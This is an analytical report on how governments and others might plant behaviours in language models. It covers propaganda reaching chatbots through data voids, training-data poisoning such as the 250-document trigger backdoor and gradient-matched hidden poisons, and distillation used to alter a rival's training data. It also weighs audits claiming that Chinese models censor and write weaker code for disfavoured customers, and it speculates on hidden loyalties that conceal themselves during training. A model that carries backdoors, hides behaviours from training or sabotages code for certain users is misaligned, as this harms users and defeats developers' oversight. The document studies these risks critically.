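A deliberate campaign can exploit a data void, because a planted page has the least competition there. Lawfare describes how Storm-1516, a Russian operation, spreads its stories through so many outlets that they eventually appear in search results, whether or not anyone intended to influence chatbots. Propagandists can also create a void themselves by inventing a subject that no reliable outlet has covered.

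Voids are likely to be larger in languages with little web text, where one government's outlets may supply much of what a search finds. Adding other governments' articles only partly fixes this. In Li and colleagues' experiment on territorial disputes, models given articles from all the claimant countries answered more consistently across languages than models given articles from just one, but they agreed less often with Wikipedia, the experiment's answer key.

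### A contract to influence chatbots

Israel has openly paid for this kind of work. In September 2025 the magazine Responsible Statecraft reported on a US foreign-agent filing showing that Clock Tower X, a firm run by Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, had a $6 million contract to work for the Israeli government. Most of the work was conventional messaging aimed at young Americans, but it also included websites and other content meant to produce "GPT framing results" in chatbot conversations.

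The wording doesn't make clear whether the firm hoped to influence searches or training. Searches seem more likely, because a contract of a few months could produce results there, while training data might take a year or more to reach a released model. Companies already buy similar services to get chatbots to mention their products. There is no public evidence that the campaign changed any chatbot's answers.

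The filing makes the Israeli contract much less secret than the Pravda network, whose operators do not declare who directs them. But few chatbot users would know about the filing, so any change the contract caused in a model's weights could still count as a planted behaviour.

### How propaganda gets past crawlers and filters

DFRLab's 2026 audit is one of the few attempts to trace propaganda into training data. It examined Common Crawl, a free public archive that many developers use. Each monthly crawl adds about 2 billion pages. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site, up from 37 a year earlier, which is equivalent to only 0.002 percent of a single crawl. DFRLab says this material will "almost certainly" skew future models, but it did not test that.

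It could not do so with the model it had, Llama 3.1 405B Base, because Meta's training data for that model ended in December 2023, before the site published most of its articles. Instead, DFRLab gave the model the first sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Llama reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and repetition makes memorisation more likely.

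Other propaganda failed to reach Llama. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, but Llama reproduced none of the articles that DFRLab tried. Meta's filters may have removed them. Many sites in Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese public relations firms, load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archive contains only empty pages from those sites. Paid press releases on the same sites used plain HTML, and Llama could reproduce one from Chinese state television about a documentary on the Iraq War. Whoever built the Glassbridge sites apparently didn't design them for AI crawlers.

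Reciting an article is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because a base model continues any text it is given. DFRLab did not show that Llama would assert the biolabs story when someone asked about biological weapons.

A widely repeated claim about DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, needs similar caution because it remains unproven. Banerjee and Aarne state that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the model by placing malicious text in public code repositories, but their summary offers no evidence. To demonstrate this, someone would need to show that the prompt said to trigger the backdoor works on the downloaded weights without web access, but not on a comparable model trained without the text. Otherwise, the chatbot might have found the text through a search, or the prompt might be able to get around safety training without a backdoor.

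### State media that nobody aimed at AI

The strongest evidence that governments influence models through web text comes from state-coordinated articles that were not part of any operation against AI. Waight and colleagues found that Chinese web text matched such articles most often on the subjects the state cares about most. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, about 3 to 24 percent matched, roughly two to fifteen times the overall rate.

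To check whether commercial models had learned from this material, Waight and colleagues took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and gave five models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of Chinese web text in general. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original Llama 2 answered yes, as did a copy given extra training on 64,000 ordinary Chinese web documents, but a copy given extra training on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

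The researchers then put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English and translated each pair of answers into one language. Nine raters, who didn't know which answer was which, judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 percent, the same as chance. When a language model did the judging, the figure was 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus, but 69 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet.

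The pattern extends beyond China. The study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their main language's speakers, so most text in that language probably comes from that country. The less free a country's press, the more answers in its language favoured its rulers, compared with answers in English. Messing, a co-author of the study, repeated the audit on newer models in 2026 and reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. Good Authority, a political science site, describes the same pattern in GPT-5.5.

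These audits are correlational. People who live under censorship may avoid criticising their rulers online, which would make ordinary text more favourable through state control rather than state media, even if the models never saw a state article. Post-training may also differ between languages. The Llama 2 experiment does isolate a cause, but it added the articles after the model's original pretraining, so only English-language post-training came later to dilute them. Ordinary Chinese web text also moved the answers towards the government, though by less than the state articles did. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that the influence of state media best fits the combined results.

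They expect such influence to be greatest when a government publishes a lot, phrases its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in its own country. The Pravda network's English site publishes a lot, but in the language with the most competing text. A government that controls most of the news in a small language probably has more influence, without trying to, over AI answers in that language than the Pravda network has over answers in English.

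### The experiment with 250 documents

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways an attacker could get material into public training collections. Some image collections are lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses had expired. For about $60, an attacker could have bought enough of them to replace 0.01 percent of the images in either of two large collections. Wikipedia, which is used in text collections, publishes copies of itself on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could insert a false statement just before a copy was made. The statement would stay in the copy even if volunteers corrected the article minutes later.

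This left open how much poisoned text an attack needs. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model received clean text in proportion to its size. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then had a short trigger string, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

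With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training text. This also held when they trained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, although that backdoor slowly weakened with further training on clean text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models much harder to attack.

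DFRLab overstates this result when it cites it as showing that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of very large and highly capable models. The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, compared with 405 billion for the Llama model that DFRLab itself tested, and only answers to prompts containing the trigger changed. Anthropic, which took part in the study, said it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. It also pointed out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting pages into the training data at all, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer.

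### Why beliefs and loyalties should cost more

A trigger is cheap to plant partly because no other text contradicts it. In a very simple picture of pretraining, the probability that a model continues a context c with a particular text y is the share of training documents in which y follows c:

P(y | c) ≈ n(c, y) / n(c)

If the trigger appears only in the attacker's 250 documents, and gibberish follows it in all of them, the attacker's share of the relevant documents is 100 percent. Adding a trillion tokens of clean text doesn't change that share, because none of it contains the trigger. If the attacker instead wants the model to blame Ukraine for the war, and 100,000 other documents say otherwise, the share is 250/100,250, or about 0.25 percent. On an obscure subject with only 50 other documents, it would be 250/300, or about 83 percent. Data voids, which are subjects with little written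 about them, may therefore help propagandists influence model training as well as search results.

Besides counting, real models generalise from related text and learn which kinds of source make which claims. Counting alone can't explain why 100 documents failed, but it does explain why a constant number of documents might be enough for a trigger and not for a contested belief.

Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested beliefs more directly, on models with up to 7 billion weights. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining data could make a model favour one product over another or repeat a false fact, and the effect persisted measurably through post-training. In a collection the size of FineWeb, 0.1 percent would be 15 billion tokens, or about 9 million documents as long as those Souly and colleagues used. The 40,000 archived Pravda pages are far fewer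 than that, though a smaller share might also work, particularly if the effect depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the data.

An attacker might also disguise the poison. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models to associate a secret prompt with a secret response when neither appeared in the training data. During training, each text pushes the model's weights in a direction called its gradient. The researchers used a trained model to compose texts whose gradients matched the direction of the secret pair's gradient as closely as possible. Poisoning less than 0.005 percent of the training tokens was enough to teach the association to models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

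A developer who searched its data for the secret response would not find it. However, the attacker needs to know the target model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues also counted a success whenever the right token was among the model's 20 most likely predictions, and their secrets were random strings of tokens, which no ordinary text contradicts. They intended the method to let a dataset's owner detect that someone had trained on it.

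A secret loyalty would be harder to plant than any of these. The model would have to recognise its principal's interests, and find a suitable way to serve them, in situations the planted documents never described. Post-training is also more likely to remove a loyalty than a backdoor. A backdoor stays inactive during post-training because the developer's examples don't contain the trigger, so nothing corrects it directly. A loyalty that affects many ordinary answers would show up in those examples, and the developer would train it away, perhaps without realising what it was. To survive, the loyalty would probably have to include a tendency to hide during training, which none of these experiments tried to teach through web pages.

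## Distillation as a route into a foreign model

Developers collect training data from rivals' chatbots as well as from the open web. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. A Chinese developer that distils Claude or GPT lets an American company write part of its training data. If the American company worked out which accounts belonged to the Chinese developer, it could change the answers it sent them, on its own initiative or at its government's request. It would need no insider or contractor, because the Chinese developer would train on the altered answers itself. American companies also distil Chinese models, so Chinese developers could do the same to them.

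Most distillation is uncontroversial. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies routinely distil their own largest models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, and that academics distil commercial models for research. The current dispute is about companies that break a rival's terms of use by copying its model.

### How a teacher's answers shape the student

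Suppose T(y | x) is the probability that the teacher gives answer y to prompt x, and S(y | x) is the same probability for the student. Training on the teacher's answers reduces this quantity, summed over possible answers and averaged over the prompts:

loss = −Σ T(y | x) log S(y | x)

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities, S, equal the teacher's, T. If the teacher recommends a certain encryption library in 30 percent of its answers to a question, a student that fits the data perfectly will also recommend it 30 percent of the time, even if nobody at the copying company has noticed. If the teacher's developer raised that rate in answers sent to the copier's accounts, the student's rate would rise too.

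In practice the copier has a good deal of control. It chooses the questions, can discard answers that fail its checks, and mixes the rest with other data, so the teacher's owner can influence only what the copier asks about. Supplying enough altered answers is less of an obstacle. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger that made models output gibberish, and 250 would be about one in 64,000 of those exchanges. Their models learned from web text rather than a chatbot's answers, so this is only a rough indication of how rare the altered answers could be.

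### The September advisory

The US government's most detailed account of the copying is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September 2026. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

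The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or the dates may be wrong.

The U.S. agencies judge that the copying happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that the government ordered it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this judgement is an inference and that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state direction.

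The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* reports that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses such claims to contain its industry.

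Outsiders could also plant behaviours through the copiers' supply chain. The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which resell access to American models and hide the customer's location. The operator of a station handles both the questions and the answers, so an intelligence service that ran one could alter the answers without the developer's help. Tom's Hardware reports that copiers also buy logs of other people's conversations with the models, and a seller could doctor those. No public evidence suggests that any government has done either.

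### What the agencies want developers to alter

The agencies advise American developers to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts to attenuate the payoffs". Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the methods:

| Recommended change | Likely effect on the student |
|---|---|
| Less depth of reasoning | It learns less about how to solve hard problems |
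| Correct information, reached by a different line of reasoning | It sees no consistent method to imitate |
| Inconsistent style | It learns a less uniform way of writing |
| A silent switch to a weaker model | It learns from a worse teacher |
| Controlled noise added to outputs | It learns less precisely |

All of these measures lower the value of the data. None of them involves false answers, hidden flaws in code, triggers or political slant, and one explicitly keeps the information correct. A weaker model will make more mistakes, and noise can reduce accuracy, but nobody chooses which mistakes the student learns. The advice is looser once a developer has confirmed that an account is copying. The developer may then alter responses without telling the operator, and could read that as permission to go further, although the stated purpose is still to reduce what the copier gains.

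The reason for the secrecy is that a copier that learned of the switch could move to another account. The agencies say the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes, but The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected because of heavy, legitimate use would get worse answers and have no way to know.

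The leading developers have mostly described measures that restrict what copiers can collect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) claims that new methods reduced the amount of data copiers obtained by around 90 to 99 percent. The measures listed in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* include a classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries, but not altered answers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. A customer blocked by mistake can at least see that something has happened. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* similarly reports that an automated attack recovered hidden reasoning 54.0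 percent of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but 0.2 percent of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra.

These are the companies' own figures, and RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) doubts that technical measures alone will remove the incentive to copy. A government that wanted to plant behaviours in Chinese models through distillation would need the copying to continue, but the American companies want to stop it.

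### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Keeping only answers on harmless subjects may not protect a copier. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, wrote nothing but sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers acquired the trait, even though the researchers had filtered out anything that referred to it.

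Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on small open-weight models. They gave the teacher a system prompt saying it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output containing anything else and trained the student on 10,000 of the remaining outputs, without that system prompt. Then they asked the student 50 questions, 100 times each, and counted how often it mentioned the animal. A version of Alibaba's Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training and 50.4 percent after the best run that used its default system prompt.

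Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on teacher and student starting from the same model, or closely related ones. The mathematics of a single small training step shows why. Let w be the shared starting weights and w + d the teacher's weights after someone has trained in a trait, with d small. For an input x, the two models' outputs then differ by about J(x)d, where J(x) records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

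s = η × average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

where η sets the size of the step. To see whether this goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by d:

d · s = η × average of |J(x)d|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the training step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, even if every input is a list of numbers. The step may be tiny, though, and may not transfer the trait. If the student starts from different weights, the two models no longer share J(x), and the argument fails.

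This mostly rules out subliminal transfer between rival laboratories, because models such as Claude and DeepSeek's do not share starting weights. It could still affect a company that builds on another developer's open-weight model and then trains on outputs from a related model. But that company has already downloaded the rival's weights, along with anything planted in them, so the outputs would add a danger only if the rival had changed the teacher model after releasing the weights.

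Even when the models share a starting point, the effect is fragile. When Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt during testing, the best wolf result fell to 13.1 percent. The effect also depended on LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small set of adjustments to them. It was strongest with a moderate number of adjustments and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Calling the whole phenomenon an artefact of LoRA may go too far, however, because they worked mainly with two small models, and OpenAI does not disclose the training method behind the service on which Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results.

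### A student that did not inherit censorship

In July 2026 CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds AI models for regulated industries, tested whether political censorship passes from a Chinese teacher model to an American student model. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, refused some politically sensitive questions and answered others in ways favourable to China. The student, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, was trained on financial reasoning data.

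The study used 152 pairs of prompts, according to Semafor, which first reported it. Each pair matched a question about China with a similar one that did not mention it, and AI models from four American companies judged the answers. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of them, while the student said evidence showed that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, wrote in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* that the teacher's answers to sensitive questions were seven standard deviations from what the company expected. The student still behaved like its American base model.

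This result is compatible with subliminal learning, though it looks like the opposite. CTGT's teacher and student came from different base models, and Cloud and colleagues would have predicted no hidden transfer between them. The student was also unlikely to learn the censorship from the content of the teacher's answers, because exercises in pricing options rarely involve subjects such as Xinjiang. A student trained on DeepSeek's answers about Chinese history might well have repeated them. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer.

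The company also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells distilled models, and Gorlla told Semafor that fear of inherited censorship had made financial firms hesitate. Semafor reports that the company's products do not use Chinese models, but evidence that distillation is politically safe could still help its business. Other researchers could put CTGT's conclusion to a much harder test by repeating the experiment with general conversation as the training data.

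### What passes, and whether altering it is planting

A student mostly learns what appears in the answers its developer keeps. OpenAI warns, for example, that a student can acquire a model's skills without its safeguards. If the copier collects only successful answers to programming problems, the student may not pick up the teacher's refusals or its politics. A government that wanted to influence a copier would therefore do best to target the subjects copiers collect most. The Chinese companies mainly sought reasoning, coding and the ability to carry out tasks with software tools, so flawed code would be more likely to get through than a political opinion.

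The changes that the American agencies recommend are deliberate and secret, as planting is, but they do not amount to planting because they are meant to make the student less capable, without teaching it any particular behaviour. A regular pattern that let the teacher's owner prove the copying would be a planted behaviour if the student reproduced it, though a harmless one.

A developer would clearly be planting a behaviour if it sent copiers code with a chosen flaw, or a false account of some event, so that the model trained on those answers would repeat it. If a government had arranged this, the behaviour would also be state-directed. Little new machinery would be needed, because a system that identifies suspected copiers and silently changes their answers can deliver a flaw as easily as a shorter explanation. The main deterrent may be that the flaw could come back to the United States.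 Several of the accused companies publish their weights, and American firms build on them. Semafor notes that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, used one of Moonshot's Kimi models as the base for its own, so a flaw planted in Kimi through Claude's answers could end up in an American product.

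## Whether Chinese open-weight models carry state-directed behaviours

American officials worry more about what Chinese developers might build into their models than about flaws that reach the models from outside. The dispute involves four claims of very different strength: that the models refuse to discuss some subjects, that they promote official narratives, that they write weaker code for people the Chinese government dislikes, and that someone deliberately built backdoors into them. Commentators often treat evidence for the milder claims as support for the claim about backdoors, but the evidence gets much weaker as the claims become more serious.

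### Refusals on political questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (versions of Llama and GPT). The questions covered events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Pan and Xu asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations.

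When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused 0 to 2.8 percent of the time. The CEIAS summary, which gives 30 to 60 percent for Chinese models, leaves out ChatGLM. Some answers were completely wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than the American models on this measure.

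Censored training text could explain part of the gap, since a model can't learn much about events missing from the Chinese web. If it explained the whole gap, the Chinese models should answer far more freely in English. They refused less in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not just worse at answering questions in general. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four released before China's content rules took effect in August 2023, though Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might also explain this.

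Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals. But the regulator has described its own involvement. In a public account of a 2025 campaign, which Pan and Xu cite, it reported that BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. Together with the published rules, this leaves little doubt that many of the refusals are state-directed.

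A refusal alone does not show state direction, because American models also refuse some political requests. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, compared how models responded to requests for material such as critical flyers and poems about different countries. Fortune (2026) reports that the board gave ten models from six companies, five of them American, identical prompts about five countries with restrictive speech laws and five with relatively permissive ones. The tests took place in Australia, but American models sometimes behaved as though the restrictive countries' laws applied there. The board thinks applications built on these models could inadvertently spread such restrictions.

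Comparing how a model handles criticism of China with how it handles other political claims can help separate censorship from general caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual criticisms of China, such as the statement that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Ten of the models complied almost as often as they did on harmless political claims. Claude Opus 5 complied more often on the criticisms of China (83 percent) than on the harmless claims (70 percent). *InfoOps Bench* attributes part of the poor scores of two Chinese laboratories to political censorship rather than safety training.

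### Official narratives

A model can also answer a question in a way that steers the user towards the government's view. For Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, the research group China Media Project tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese models. None was completely free of what the group calls Chinese information guidance, according to Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*. For example, when a tester asked Kimi for programmes that preserve Uyghur culture, it recommended an initiative linked to universities with ties to government messaging and played down independent initiatives.

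A China Media Project researcher also got Alibaba's Qwen3 to list the principles behind its answer about China's international reputation. The principles included staying positive, focusing on achievements and avoiding criticism. For the United States, the model listed neutrality and objectivity instead. This evidence is suggestive, but a model can generate principles that nobody wrote, so the list may not match anything in Alibaba's training instructions.

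Policy Genome, a non-profit, asked six models from different countries seven questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were mostly accurate, while several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin claims or added misleading details. Seven questions is a small sample, and DeepSeek could have learned these claims from Russian web text without any instruction from Beijing.

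The CEIAS experiment is larger, and its results are harder to explain by web text. Four Chinese models answered the same 40 questions about each of 37 places, on subjects from cuisine to sovereignty disputes. Claude scored every answer from 0 to 3 for how far material about China had displaced material about the place. Excluding Taiwan, 551 of the 5,760 English answers (about one in ten) scored 2 or 3. On sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. One Kimi answer about Australia's view of the international order soon turned into praise for China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

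The topic mattered much more than the country. Questions about political opposition or human rights produced these diversions whether the country was a friend or rival of China, while questions about food or geography usually didn't. Taiwan was the exception, since even a question about its cuisine could prompt a statement that the island belongs to China.

On the ten topics with the most diversions, the diversion rate rose from 24 percent in English to 59 percent in Mandarin. Zhipu's GLM-5 went from 8 to 62 percent, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 stayed at about 14 percent in both languages. Chinese training text probably contributes to the increase, given what Waight and colleagues found about state-scripted articles. But English web pages about Australian foreign policy seldom shift to praising the Chinese Communist Party, so something else must explain the English diversions. Training to give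 approved answers on sensitive topics could explain them, and so could a system prompt on the service.

### What remains in a downloaded copy

Pan and Xu sent their questions through APIs, and CEIAS used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts. Neither study can therefore show whether a behaviour came from the model's weights or from something the host added.

Content filters cause some of the refusals. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about annual reports. Eight models from Chinese providers refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts, or 0.08 percent, and no other model refused. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned distiller, because its annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 refused no questions when the researchers accessed it through an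 intermediary, but they warn that Moonshot's own service might still filter the same questions.

Other refusals persist when researchers run the weights themselves. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tested the full DeepSeek-R1 weights without DeepSeek's app or programming interface, so no external filter was present. The model refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In some of these cases, its visible reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. CEIAS cites another study, R1dacted, that also found censorship in locally run R1 weights.

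*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature, or recurring pattern of internal activity, associated with Chinese government positions in a DeepSeek-R1 model and in Qwen3. A website filter could not create such a feature. To measure its effect, the researchers strengthened or weakened the feature while the model answered 30 neutral questions about subjects such as Tibet and press freedom, and had Claude rate the answers for censorship.

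*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, one version of R1 consistently deviated from the comparison models, most of them Western, but the copy on Amazon Web Services did not. Neither version stood out on American politics. Amazon's copy may have had different settings, or the average over many questions may have hidden refusals on a few. Underreported China also mentions differences between Kimi's online and downloadable versions. DeepSeek-R1's weights do seem to contain some censorship, but the censorship rate measured on one hosted copy does not reliably predict the rate on another.

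Anyone who has the weights can try to train the censorship out. In 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove it. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a similar process that Luria's company, Hirundo, sells as "Westernization". On Hirundo's own benchmark, the process cut the share of a Qwen3.6 model's answers that were censored or followed the party line from 89.8 to 2.8 percent. The China Media Project found traces of censorship in models retrained by other developers, though some of those developers may not have been trying to remove it. The American model that CTGT trained on DeepSeek's answers to financial questions never acquired the censorship.

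### Three tests of code for disfavoured customers

Weaker code for certain customers would be much harder to notice than censorship, which a user can see by asking the right question. CrowdStrike, Hirundo and the defence contractor Booz Allen, in its *What's in America's Code?* (2026), have each reported that models write weaker code in this way. All three have a commercial interest in the subject. CrowdStrike sells protection for AI systems, Booz Allen promotes its tools for evaluating foreign models, and Hirundo sells a product that it says fixes the problem.

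| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Luria (Hirundo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the main result | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion weights |
| Customers compared | Industrial control system in Tibet, against none named | US federal agency, against none named | US defence contractor, against a Chinese one |
| How it judged the code | A language model scored it | Several methods, combined in one score | Attacks on the running app |
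| Main result | 27.2% vulnerable, against 19% | Score 130% higher | 70% hackable, against 59% |
| Sample | 250 answers per phrase | 1,016 scored runs in the whole study | 190 apps per customer |

CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, adding irrelevant phrases to the system prompt, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It tried 121 versions of the prompt, including one with no added phrase, and ran each task five times per version. A model scored the answers, and in a sample of 85 it agreed with a human 91 percent of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

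The rise from 19 to 27.2 percent is 8.2 percentage points. If all the answers are independent, the typical chance variation in that difference (its standard error) is about 3.8 points, so the rise is about 2.2 standard errors. That would be fairly good evidence if CrowdStrike had planned only this comparison, but with 120 phrases to compare against the baseline, about three would appear significantly worse by chance even if none had any effect.

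The comparison also changes two things at once, since the phrase mentions both an industrial control system and Tibet. Comparing it with a phrase about a control system somewhere else would isolate the effect of Tibet. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code more generally. This would be much stronger evidence than the result for a single phrase, but CrowdStrike doesn't give the rates.

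In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a complete website for Uyghurs. The site worked and had a password system, but it never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. CrowdStrike repeated the request, and every site had severe flaws. A website for football fans also had flaws, but much milder ones.

On the forum LessWrong, a user called gersonkroiz reported that a group had tried several ways to replicate the main result without success, but cautioned that CrowdStrike had left out many details and that the group lacked a security background. In one attempt, the group tested two of the phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference. With only 100 answers per phrase, a real rise from 19 to 27.2 percent would be about 1.4 standard errors, so a test of this size would usually miss it. The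 failure is therefore only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result.

Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials in May 2026 on four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. Telling Qwen3-Coder that the customer was a US federal agency raised its vulnerability score by 130 percent. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose by 20 percent or less, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent. Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, including Claude, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

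The technical appendix makes the 130 percent figure look less reliable. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, partly because the models refused so many tasks. If the scored runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 phrases, there would be fewer than eight programs for each combination. The appendix includes no significance tests. It also states that the Chinese models refused the China-related version of a set of government tasks "in all cases", but its chart shows average refusal rates of at most 80 percent.

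Comparing prompts that name a federal agency with prompts that name no customer is also a poor way to detect hostility to America, because the mention of any government might lead a model to attempt a more elaborate program, with more places for mistakes. Booz Allen's list of phrases included a Chinese central government agency, which would have made a better control.

Hirundo's design avoids some of these problems. Qwen3-Coder built the same service, which stores users' private secrets, 190 times for a US defence contractor and 190 times for a Chinese one. Hirundo counted an app as hackable only if a ready-made attack worked on it. The standard error of the difference between 70 and 59 percent is

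√(0.70 × 0.30 / 190 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 190) ≈ 0.049

The gap of 0.11 is therefore about 2.3 standard errors. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2.4 percent of the time.

But Luria also reports two other gaps. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to leak users' secrets, and when the prompt asked for secure code, apps for the US contractor were 27 percent more likely to be hackable than those for neutral customers. A simple correction for three comparisons triples the 2.4 percent to about 7 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The fair correction may be larger, because Hirundo measured two kinds of flaw for several customers.

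The claim that removing the model's political alignment closed the gap is weaker still. Even if the altered model's gap was exactly zero, the drop from 11 points compares two uncertain gaps, so its standard error is about 7 points and the drop is only 1.6 standard errors. Luria also writes that CrowdStrike could not show where the behaviour was located, although CrowdStrike had run the raw weights.

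### Planting, side effects and chance

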